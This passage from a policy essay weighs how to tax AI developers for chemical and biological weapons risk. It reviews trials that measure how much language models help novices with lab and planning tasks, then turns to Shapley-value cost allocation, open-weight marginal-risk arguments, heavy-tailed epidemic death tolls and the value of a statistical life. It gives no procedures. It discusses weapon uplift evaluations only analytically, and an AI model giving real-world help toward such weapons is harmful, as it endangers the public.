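Developers have used several of these comparisons. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, argued for comparing a model with the most easily accessible alternative, which it took to be the internet. In April 2026 Anthropic compared Claude Mythos Preview with the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. OpenAI compared its 2025 open model with the models people could already get, including several free ones from China.

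Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* recounts that early sceptics also argued a chatbot cannot tell an attacker anything a search engine would not find. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic risks, replies in the article that getting one synthesised answer is very different from hunting for the pieces and probably failing. Search without AI is also disappearing as a baseline, because search engines now put AI answers at the top of the page.

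For a company deciding whether to release a model tomorrow, the last row is the most accurate, since rival models will be available either way. But if every developer uses that row, the risk can grow a great deal without any of them paying much for it. Ten successive releases that each raise the chance of an attack by 10% over the models already on sale will together raise it by 159%. A fixed baseline such as 2023 includes the whole increase, but it makes the tenth developer pay for risk that the other nine added.

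### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on how much AI helps beyond a search engine comes from the trial whose results Parry and colleagues' panel tried to predict. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Righetti, who made the estimate of 12,000 additional deaths a year, was a senior author.

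The participants could use a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Seventy-seven were randomly assigned to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Both groups' tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Participants received only safety training and a short course on using AI, so they had to work out the methods and pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

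Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate.

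The trial was too small for such low success rates. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the 6.6% they observed without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true success rate 1.4 times as high with AI, from the same 6.6%, a trial would need about 1,600 people in each group, more than twenty times as many in total as this one had.

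Results on individual tasks gave some signs that AI helped. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. It became significant when Hong and colleagues counted only people who had attended nearly every session, but they tested several tasks in two ways, which made it more likely that at least one result would be significant by chance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps they tracked, but these results are not independent, since someone who gets ahead early tends to stay ahead.

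Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI would multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They found an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all, which leaves about a 1-in-7 chance that it makes no difference or lowers the novice's chance of success. The 1.42 estimate is probably the best single number available for how much AI helps with hands-on biology.

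### Bad advice or clumsy hands

AI may have helped so much less than the forecasters expected because laboratory work depends on tacit skill, which a chatbot cannot pass on in text. Some of the participants' answers fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, and the AI users became less confident over the weeks that AI was helpful. Meanwhile, the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

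Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give a different explanation for part of the failure. They and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the AI group's chat logs and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on a task that began on a computer, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a way of joining them. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but only 12 of them succeeded, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those instead. Only 29 used a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

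The models had caused some of these mistakes with bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer give it. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and 41% had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. It also covers only one task, but it is still a good reason not to treat 1.4 as permanent.

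As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Rodriguez and colleagues tested the newer models' advice but did not test what beginners could do with it. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, published one trial author's account of why such studies fall behind new models. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and AI companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. The trial author would like to see a trial about every six months. Two a year at that price would cost $3.8 million, which is small compared with the taxes that would depend on the results.

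### Smaller trials and trials on paper

The few other hands-on laboratory trials have been small, short or both. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which an attacker could not count on. In preparatory sessions, an earlier version of ChatGPT repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button that the machines did not have.

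AI seems to help much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models came from about the same period as those in Hong and colleagues' trial, so better models cannot explain much of the gap between 4.16 and that trial's 1.42.

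Most of the written tests relied on just ten people, who alternated between working with and without AI, so the results are better evidence about these tests than about novices in general. The models often did better alone than novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting all they could from them. People may learn to use AI better or leave more of the work to it, which would increase the uplift from the same model.

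In planning trials, participants write a plan or method, which is cheaper to study than laboratory work. In RAND's exercise, published in 2024, teams playing attackers planned a biological attack with or without a language model from 2023, and expert graders found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. By July 2025, only Anthropic among seven leading developers had reported a human uplift trial, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon.

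Trials of this kind exist for 2026 models. Anthropic asked biologists with doctoral-level training to write a complete method for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders checked for 18 errors that would each ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, and the 10 who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. A control group of six people with only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group.

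The drop from 6.6 errors to 4.3 is hard to turn into a change in risk. Every method contained at least one fatal error and would have failed as written. The improvement might have added nothing to an attacker's chance of success, or it might have saved months for someone able to find and correct the remaining mistakes. The comparison also depends on which older model the authority picks. Users of Claude Opus 4.5 made only 5.6 errors, so moving to the newer Opus 4.6 seemed to increase errors. This may be because the groups were small and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours of work over four days instead of three.

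Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude Mythos 5 model had significantly helped chemists plan a new chemical weapon. Seven people in that trial had the model and three did not, so one unusually able chemist in the control group could have changed the result. In a separate exercise, five teams used the model to plan a biological catastrophe, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic has since judged, in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but that judgment doesn't include a number a tax authority could use.

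### From a trial result to a price

Suppose attackers have a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of carrying out a $10 billion attack without AI, for an expected loss of $10 million a year. An analyst might reason that the attack has four practical stages and that AI multiplies the chance of passing each one by 1.4. AI would then multiply the chance of the whole attack by 1.4⁴, or 3.8, and the tax would be $28 million. With the ends of the interval, 0.74 and 2.62, the same calculation multiplies the chance of an attack by 0.3 and 47, so AI's effect could range from preventing $7 million in expected losses a year to adding $460 million.

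This range assumes that the errors at the four stages are fully correlated. If they were independent, the range would be about 1.1 to 14, which would make AI look almost certain to help attackers even though the trial found no significant difference. The errors are probably partly correlated, because some of the uncertainty is about how much AI helps in general and some is about how that help varies from task to task.

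Hong and colleagues' estimates are also evidence against multiplying the ratios for individual tasks. Three tasks at 1.42 each would give a ratio of 2.9 for the core sequence, but the same statistical model estimated 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. One likely reason is that people able to finish all three tasks would often have passed the easier ones anyway. More than half of the group without AI kept cells alive, so even perfect help could not have doubled the success rate for that task.

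Forecasters expect still less of a trial's uplift to carry over into real attacks. Parry and colleagues' panel linked a fivefold improvement in the laboratory to only about a doubling of the outbreak risk. If smaller improvements carry over in the same proportion on a logarithmic scale, a ratio of 1.32 in the laboratory means a rise in risk of about 13%. The three approaches give very different taxes on the same $10 million baseline:

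| How the analyst uses the trial | Risk multiplied by | Tax per year |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the per-task ratio over four stages | 3.8 | $28 million |
| Use the ratio for the three-task sequence | 1.32 | $3.2 million |
| Scale that ratio down as the forecasters did | about 1.13 | $1.3 million |

The smallest figure is based partly on opinion, and the forecasters were also considering laboratory accidents. But the largest figure is the hardest to defend, because it applies a multiplier to a number that showed no such increase in the trial's data.

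All the figures leave out much of what an attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, split the work into separate tasks and made some easier than in real life. Götting points out in Transformer that most tests cover the design and production of a dangerous pathogen, while researchers know less about how AI would affect the planning and logistics of an attack. A trial with volunteers also cannot show whether AI would lead more people to attempt an attack.

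The participants also differed from attackers in ways that make the result hard to adjust. They could not study at home, ask anyone for help or continue after eight weeks, whereas a determined attacker might practise for years. But they did not have to hide their work or fear arrest. Most were beginners, and nobody seems to have run a comparable laboratory trial with trained biologists, who start much closer to being able to carry out an attack. METR's author accepts that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect.

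Written tests are even further from an attack. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialties, but access to o3 and similar models did not significantly help Hong and colleagues' novices finish the sequence. Experts wrote the test questions and picked out the relevant facts, but a beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which facts matter. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks, acknowledges that existing tests may miss the failed experiments and unclear images of ordinary work. Even a better test would measure only the model's ability, so an authority would also have to estimate how much of that ability an attacker could use.

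### When two models are equally useful

Even with perfect trials, it would be hard to divide the added risk among models. Suppose the expected loss is $10 million a year without AI. Either of two models, A and B, would raise it to $30 million, and having both would not raise it further, because an attacker needs only one. If A were removed, attackers would use B and the loss would stay at $30 million. A's marginal contribution is therefore zero, and so is B's. A tax on marginal contributions would collect nothing, even though the two models together add $20 million a year to the expected loss.

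The Shapley value, which the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, avoids this. The analyst imagines the models arriving one at a time, records how much each adds when it arrives, and averages over every possible order:

Shapley value of m = average over all orders of [L(earlier arrivals and m) − L(earlier arrivals)].

If A arrives first, it adds $20 million and B adds nothing. If B arrives first, the figures are reversed. Each model's average is $10 million, and the two charges total the $20 million that the models jointly cause. With ten equal models, the charge for each would be $2 million.

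Marginal charges can also be too high. Some biological design tools, which predict or design proteins, are hard for beginners to use, but researchers quoted in Transformer expect AI agents to start running them for users. Suppose a chatbot and a design tool each add no harm alone but add $20 million of harm together. Removing either one would prevent all of it, so each has a marginal contribution of $20 million and the government would collect $40 million, twice the harm. The Shapley value is again $10 million each.

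Shapley charges add up to the right total, but they do not always lead to the right decisions, which is the purpose of a Pigouvian tax. Suppose A is worth $6 million a year to society, not counting the weapons risk, and B is worth $50 million. A Shapley charge of $10 million would drive A off the market. Attackers would switch to B, so the public would lose $6 million in benefits and be no safer. A marginal charge of zero would keep both models in use, which is better here because together they are worth far more than the $20 million in expected harm.

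Now suppose B is worth only $12 million. The two models are worth $18 million together and cause $20 million of harm, so society would be slightly better off without them. With marginal charges, both developers pay nothing and stay. With Shapley charges, A leaves first, B's charge rises to $20 million, and B leaves too, which is the right outcome here. A regulator who knew these values could work out which models to allow, but one who does not know them cannot tell which rule will do less damage.

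The Shapley value also requires far more information, because the formula uses the expected loss for every possible combination of models, and 20 models have about a million combinations. A government would have to sort models into a few classes and treat those in each class as interchangeable. It would also have to stop developers from changing their bills by releasing one model under several names. As rivals caught up, the charge would fall for the first company to reach a dangerous level of ability, even though its model had not become any safer.

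### Open weights and the marginal-risk argument

Developers and defenders of open models usually argue from marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what exists without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) sets out questions that any claim about the dangers of open models should answer, including how large the risk and how strong the defences would be without them. It applies these questions to a 2023 paper by Gopal and colleagues, which warned that open models could give untrained people access to pandemic agents. It finds that the 2023 paper described the threat clearly but did not analyse how an attacker would manage without AI or make a comparison with what was already on the internet. That is a fair criticism of the 2023 paper as a basis for a tax, because a model does not add a danger that attackers could create just as easily without it.

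OpenAI used a similar argument for its open release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) gives extra weight to "differential harm", the change in malicious capabilities compared with existing technology. The researchers trained OpenAI's model further to bring out its most dangerous abilities, then compared it with DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models without that training. This comparison should, if anything, overstate how much OpenAI's model adds.

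Comparing a model with what is already available helps with a single release decision, but it is a poor basis for charging a whole industry. Two companies about to release equally capable open models could each truthfully say that its own release adds little risk because the other model will be available anyway. This argument also gets easier to make over time, because nobody can recall an open model, so each release permanently raises the baseline for the next.

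An open model can also reduce the calculated value of a competitor's safeguards to zero. Suppose open model A alone would add $20 million a year to the risk. Model B, which its developer keeps on its own servers behind filters, would alone add $5 million. Together they add $20 million, because anyone B would help can use A instead.

| | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A, open | $15 million | $17.5 million |
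| B, with filters | $0 | $2.5 million |
| A, if B drops its filters | $0 | $10 million |
| B, if it drops its filters | $0 | $10 million |

The last two rows assume that B without filters is as dangerous as A. With marginal charges, B's developer pays nothing whether or not it keeps its filters, and dropping them would cut A's bill to zero. With Shapley charges, the filters save B's developer $7.5 million a year, even though they do not reduce the total risk in this example while A is freely available. They would reduce it if B later became better than A, so the Shapley charge rewards B's developer for keeping filters before they make a difference. This would be useful for a tax meant to last, but the developer could fairly object that it is paying for harm its model does not add.

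The authority could partly solve this problem by charging for how much sooner a release brings the danger. If A's developer had waited, another developer might have released an equivalent open model six months later. In that case, A's release brought the danger forward by six months, which at $20 million a year amounts to $10 million. A one-time charge of $10 million would be easier to justify than charging nothing or charging for the full harm every year indefinitely. But the authority would have to estimate the delay, and each developer would have a strong incentive to claim that its rivals were only days behind.

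### Counting the defenders

AI also helps people prevent attacks or limit the damage, and a developer could reasonably ask for this to count. In the example where AI raises the expected loss from $10 million to $30 million, suppose the same models speed up vaccines and detection enough to halve the harm of any attack. The expected loss falls to $15 million, so AI's net contribution is $5 million instead of $20 million. If defensive AI cut the harm by three quarters, the expected loss would be $7.5 million, which is $2.5 million less than without AI, so a tax equal to the net harm would become a subsidy.

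Anthropic tested a defensive use of AI in June 2026. Six biologists (three plant specialists and three general microbiologists) each worked with an expert in using AI, and had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three generalist teams beat all of the specialist teams, and graders estimated that plans like these would have taken about 72 working days on average without AI. This is an impressive saving, but the teams only produced plans and did not carry them out. Anthropic also considered the exercise the strongest sign from any of its tests that the model might replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. A tax authority could therefore use the same result to justify either a discount or a higher rate.

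Spending on defence is easier to measure than the protection it provides. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Pan and Cheng's offsets would presumably reward spending of this kind. But research that fails protects nobody, however much it costs, and a cheap improvement in detecting outbreaks might prevent enormous losses.

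The choice of baseline also affects how much credit a developer gets for helping defenders. If a rival's model could have designed the same vaccine, the developer's marginal contribution to it is zero, just as it would be for an attack. A developer cannot consistently include rival models in the baseline when the authority calculates harm but exclude them when it calculates benefit. Because a drug company already pays for the AI it uses, only the protection that reaches people outside that transaction belongs in the offset.

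Attackers may also benefit from AI before defenders do. A vaccine needs testing, manufacturing and distribution, while an attacker can ignore safety rules and needs to succeed only once. If AI adds $20 million a year in expected losses from the day of release and the defensive benefits begin five years later, expected losses rise by a total of $100 million before the public gets any protection. A developer could narrow this gap by giving vetted defenders access first. Anthropic has done something similar with Mythos 5. It blocks advanced biology work in the public version and plans to allow that work for approved users, which should preserve much of the defensive benefit while giving attackers less help.

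## The size of the loss and the problem of extreme tails

A tenfold error in the estimated harm of an attack makes every developer's bill wrong by a factor of ten, however carefully analysts measure a model's uplift. The harm from some weapons has a fairly clear upper limit, but nobody can say in advance how far a contagious disease would spread.

### What limits the harm

Chemical and radiological weapons hurt people only where the material travels. It thins out as it spreads and the victims do not produce more of it, so the attacker's supply limits the harm. A nuclear explosion can destroy the centre of a city, but every bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which states guard closely and private groups would find extremely hard to make. The harm could go far beyond one city if the explosion started a war between nuclear states.

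The amount released limits the harm from a non-contagious biological weapon, as it does for a chemical weapon. If the agent is contagious, each victim can infect others, so the number of deaths depends on how well governments contain the outbreak, and the only certain upper limit is the number of people alive.

In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, estimated the deaths from hypothetical attacks on a large city, assuming efficient delivery.

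| Weapon | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| Chemical | 300 to 8,000 |
| Nuclear, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb | 23,000 to 80,000 |
| Biological, not contagious | 130,000 to 3 million |

The chemical and biological ranges each cover a factor of more than 20, while the nuclear range covers a factor of less than four, probably because physicists know fairly well how far blast and heat reach. Real attacks, including the Tokyo subway attack and the anthrax letters, have killed far fewer people.

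Deaths can also be a poor guide to the total loss. The FBI put the damage from the anthrax letters at more than $1 billion, or over $200 million for each person killed. In 2007 the risk analysts Heather Rosoff and Detlof von Winterfeldt expected a radiological attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach to do limited harm to health but cause losses in the tens of billions of dollars if contamination closed the harbours. In 2006 RAND estimated that a nuclear explosion at Long Beach would kill about 60,000 people and have early costs of more than $1 trillion.

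There is no comparable range for a contagious weapon. The World Health Organization estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused 14.9 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, but an outbreak from a deliberate release could die out after a few cases or kill far more people than COVID-19 did in those years.

### Averages that depend on the worst case

A distribution has a heavy tail when rare, very large losses account for much or all of the average. The standard example is the Pareto distribution. If every attack kills at least 100 people, the chance that an attack kills more than x people is

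(100/x)^α,

where α is called the tail exponent. A lower exponent means a heavier tail. When α is 1, one attack in 100 kills more than 10,000 people, and when α is 0.5, one in ten does.

Without a cap, the average is infinite whenever α is 1 or less. No attack can kill more people than there are, so the table leaves out anything above 8 billion deaths, roughly the world's population. One column uses a much lower cap, which might suit a weapon that can affect only one place.

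| Tail exponent | Median deaths (cap of 8 billion) | Average deaths (cap of 10,000) | Average deaths (cap of 8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 159 | 270 | 300 |
| 1 | 200 | 465 | 1,820 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 1,000 | 894,000 |

For the weapon with the low cap, an analyst who doesn't know which exponent is right can still estimate the average to within a factor of four. With the high cap, the averages differ by a factor of almost 3,000, although the median attack is only two and a half times as deadly in the last row as in the first. The division between contagious and other weapons matters so much for a tax because the average for a contagious weapon depends mainly on events that nobody has seen.

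In the last row, attacks that kill more than a billion people account for about 65% of the average, but only about one attack in 4,900 is that deadly. A record of 1,000 attacks would have only an 18% chance of including one.

Contagion can produce a tail like this. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that the growth rate of an epidemic can have a thin tail while the number of deaths has a very heavy one, because growth compounds. A chemical release has no such compounding growth. Suppose an outbreak has killed 100 people and the toll keeps doubling until the authorities stop it. If they have a 65% chance of stopping it before each doubling, the tail exponent is about 1.5. At 50% the exponent is 1, and at 30% it is about 0.5. Lowering that chance from 65% to 30% would raise the average toll from hundreds of people to hundreds of thousands.

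The exponent is also very hard to estimate. Suppose ten attacks have each killed at least 100 people, and an exponent of 1 fits them best. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0.5 to 1.7, so the average death toll could be anywhere from 240 to 1.2 million. Even with 400 attacks, the average could be anywhere from 920 to 4,700. START's database has very few attacks that killed even 100 people.

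### What 72 epidemics show

Natural epidemics provide a longer record. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected death tolls for 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19, which was then just beginning. The median toll was 76,000 deaths and the average was 4.9 million.

Cirillo and Taleb first tracked the largest epidemic's share of all deaths as they added more epidemics to the count. If the average is finite, this share eventually shrinks toward zero. It did not shrink, which suggested an infinite average. They do not believe the true average is infinite, because no disease can kill more people than are alive. They therefore transformed the data to remove this limit, fitted a heavy-tailed curve to the epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people, and converted the result back with a limit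 of 7.7 billion deaths. The corrected average was 7 million deaths per epidemic, over 40% higher than the simple average of the recorded data.

Cirillo and Taleb's fitted curve has an exponent of about 0.6. They varied each death toll at random by up to 20% in 10,000 copies of the data and consistently got exponents below 1, so errors of that size in old chronicles would not change the result. But this test does not address the small number of large epidemics. Only about 25 of the 72 epidemics were above the threshold, and their reported standard error gives a 95% range for the exponent of roughly 0.4 to 1.7. Exponents above 1 imply a finite average death toll even without an upper limit on deaths.

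Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution, which always has a finite average, could explain them equally well. (A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a bell curve.) When he simulated 72 epidemics from his log-normal curve, the largest one's share of the total also stayed high, so that test cannot distinguish the two curves with so few data. The Pareto exponent was 0.34 for epidemics above 33,000 deaths and rose as he raised that cut-off, as it would for log-normal data. The Pareto curve was good enough only for the 21 largest epidemics. When he included smaller ones, the log-normal fitted significantly better.

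Corral is right that the data don't settle the tail's shape, but this matters less for a price than one might expect. His log-normal curve has an average of about 25 million deaths. More than half of that comes from epidemics that would kill more people than exist, and without them the average is about 11 million. That is still higher than Cirillo and Taleb's 7 million, so a tax authority that chose the log-normal for its thinner tail could end up charging more.

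Neither figure can be used to estimate the harm from a successful biological attack. All 72 were major epidemics, many of which spread before anyone knew about germs, and most recorded biological attacks have killed nobody. But the epidemics show that the average harm from contagion depends heavily on the few worst cases, so a government that based its estimate on a run of mild outbreaks would probably set the tax too low.

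### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Some economists have argued that extreme tails can make the expected loss useless as a basis for policy. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, made the best-known version of this argument about climate change. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, called it the "dismal theorem". It runs as follows:

1. The future growth of consumption (everything people use and enjoy) is uncertain. Suppose it follows a bell curve, but nobody knows how wide the curve is. People have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations.
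2. Anyone who allows for every possible width ends up with beliefs that have heavier tails than a bell curve. More observations make these tails thinner, but no finite number makes them as thin as the tails of a bell curve whose width is known.
3. An extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. In the utility function that economists use most, its value is 1/C^η, where C is consumption compared with today and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to people living on a tenth of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people living on a hundredth of it. There is no upper limit.
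4. Far out in the tail, the value of a dollar rises faster than the probability falls. The expected value of one more certain dollar in the future is therefore infinite, and people today should apparently give up almost everything to secure it.

Weitzman kept society's willingness to pay finite by assuming a level of consumption below which civilisation ends. He tied that level to λ, the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower chance of its own destruction. With a λ of 1,000, society would give up 0.1% of its consumption to cut that chance by one in a million.

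The answer then depends on λ, which nobody knows. Weitzman calculates that with a λ of 1,000 and an η of 2, society would give up 83% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. With a λ of 100 the figure is 33%, and with a λ of 10,000 it is 98%. He concludes that replacing infinity with a large finite number does not solve the problem if the number comes from an assumption that nobody can check.

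He named biotechnology, pandemics and nuclear proliferation among the other dangers the theorem might apply to, though he considered climate change the most worrying. To reassure readers about biotechnology, he used the example of genetically modified crops. He argued that evolution has already tried endless combinations of genes, so a crop that escapes is unlikely to outcompete wild plants. That argument is much less reassuring when someone is trying to cause harm.

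### Which premise fails

Nordhaus (2010), in the discussion draft *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that a heavy tail is not enough for the theorem to hold. In a simplified version, the expected value of a dollar becomes infinite only if the risk aversion η is at least one plus the tail exponent of losses in consumption. Nordhaus estimated that exponent from the worst ten-year falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He got 4.2 for disasters in general and 2.4 for the very worst, so the theorem would need an η of at least 5.2 or 3.4. Economists usually assume about 2.

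This part of Nordhaus's reply applies poorly to weapons. The records contain wars and revolutions but no engineered pandemic, so the estimate depends on whether the worst recorded disasters are a good guide to worse ones. The estimate of 2.4 has a standard error of 0.75, and Nordhaus says this standard error is too low because his ten-year periods overlap. The most extreme observations also all come from Liberia. Cirillo and Taleb's exponent of 0.6 would easily meet the condition, but it describes deaths and cannot simply replace an exponent for consumption.

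Nordhaus also objected that the theorem does not include policy. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, for example, their probability should not affect spending on asteroid defence. This objection does apply to a weapons tax, which should cover only the outcomes that an AI model makes more likely.

Nordhaus also criticized the assumption that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption nears zero. Under Weitzman's utility function, a government should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of an impact were one in a number written as 10 followed by a million zeros. No society behaves like this, and Nordhaus thought it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

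Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, worked out the effect of such a limit. He compared a thin-tailed and a heavy-tailed distribution of global warming, both with about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C. He assumed that warming of T degrees cuts consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its former level. With an η of 2, the expected value of an extra dollar is 13 times today's value under the thin-tailed distribution and infinite under the heavy-tailed one. If the value stops rising at 6°C, when people have lost 86% of their consumption, the expected value is about 11 times today's value under the thin-tailed distribution and 9 times under the heavy-tailed one. The thin-tailed distribution now justifies more spending, because it makes serious but less extreme warming more likely.

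Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sorted critics of Weitzman's theorem into three groups. The first said the theorem shows only that the first dollar set aside for the future is infinitely valuable, so society should set aside something but need not give up nearly everything. The second denied that the tails are heavy. The third, which included Nordhaus and Pindyck, objected to the utility function. Millner accepted that the first two criticisms hold for Weitzman's original model but showed that small changes to the model bring the problem back. For example, the first criticism assumes that people can send wealth to the future with certainty, and the problem can return if even an expensive policy leaves some chance of catastrophe. He found only the third criticism convincing, but accepting it leaves open how much a society should value avoiding a catastrophe.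 Millner showed that the total across a society can be infinitely bad even when no individual regards any outcome as infinitely bad, because the most risk-averse few can dominate it.

Weitzman's theorem does not apply to chemical and radiological weapons, because he exempted risks that affect only a small part of what a society has. An attack on one port or one subway is such a risk, and so is a single nuclear explosion that does not lead to war.

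Of the replies to the theorem, those about utility apply best to contagious weapons. The theorem also fits these weapons poorly because it is about lost consumption, while a pandemic's main harm is death. After the Black Death, wages in England rose because there were fewer workers for the same land, so survivors of a terrible epidemic need not be close to starvation. Millner points out that Weitzman and his critics implicitly judge a society by its average welfare. By that standard, a plague that killed half of humanity and left the survivors as well off as before would do no harm. A weapons tax therefore has to count deaths directly and put a value on them.

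### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 100,000 people each pay $100 for a safety measure that cuts each person's risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them dies that year. Economists say the value of a statistical life in this group is $10 million. The figure describes how people trade money against small risks, not a sum for which any of them has agreed to die. Economists estimate it from the extra pay in dangerous jobs or from surveys. Weitzman used a rough estimate of about 100 times a person's annual consumption, but he called the range of published figures disturbingly wide.

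The method is reasonable for small risks spread over many people. Each person pays a small part of their income, nobody knows who will be saved, and the government spends about what those people would have chosen to spend. Righetti's estimate of 12,000 additional deaths a year fits this description. Spread over 8 billion people, those deaths add 1.5 in a million to each person's annual risk, and his $100 billion a year is about $8 million per death, or $12.50 per person.

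Using that average for a global tax raises a problem. By Weitzman's rule of thumb, someone who lives on $1,000 a year would pay about 15 cents to avoid the same risk. Using each person's own willingness to pay would make an attack on a poor country count for much less than an attack on a rich one. Many people find that repugnant, and most governments avoid it at home by using one figure for all their citizens. A single world figure of $8 million would avoid it too, but that figure would be a moral choice rather than a measure of what people would pay.

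The bigger dispute is about multiplying the figure by millions of deaths. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers valued 625,000 expected American deaths from COVID-19 at $7 million each, which came to $4.4 trillion of a total loss of about $16 trillion. At $10 million each, the deaths of all 8 billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, more than 600 years of the world's output. Nobody could pay that, so it cannot measure willingness to pay. The problem arises even for one person. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death would, at the same rate, pay $5 million to avoid a 1 in 2 risk, and few people have that much. Weitzman's 83% shows the same effect, since multiplying his λ of 1,000 by the 0.5% chance would have society pay five times what it consumes.

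Part of this objection disappears if the analyst accounts for the probability of an attack before valuing the deaths. An attack with a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of killing 10 million people causes 10,000 expected deaths a year. The average person's annual risk is then about 1 in 800,000, which is the kind of small risk the method suits. At $10 million per death, the expected loss is $100 billion a year. A developer would pay its share of this before any attack, so it does not matter that nobody could pay for all the deaths afterwards. The calculation fails only when the risk to each person is large.

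Whether 10 million deaths at once are worse than 10,000 deaths a year for 1,000 years remains in dispute. There are good reasons to think they are. A sudden catastrophe can destroy hospitals, governments and food supplies, which kills more people, and if nobody survives there are no future generations. Wages in dangerous jobs don't reflect these effects. Weitzman wanted something more like the value of a "statistical civilization", which he presumed would be much higher per person, but he could not say how much higher. Surveys give little help, since psychologists such as Paul Slovic have found that people's concern often grows much more slowly than the number of victims. This limit of human sympathy is a poor reason to give each victim of a larger attack less weight. Multiplying expected deaths by the ordinary value of a statistical life is probably about right for smaller attacks, but for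 the most extreme ones the result is best treated as a lower estimate.

### Several catastrophes at once

Even if a government had an agreed value for each catastrophe, it could not simply add the values up. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a society facing nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, deadly viruses, climate change and other disasters should not necessarily avert them all, even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost.

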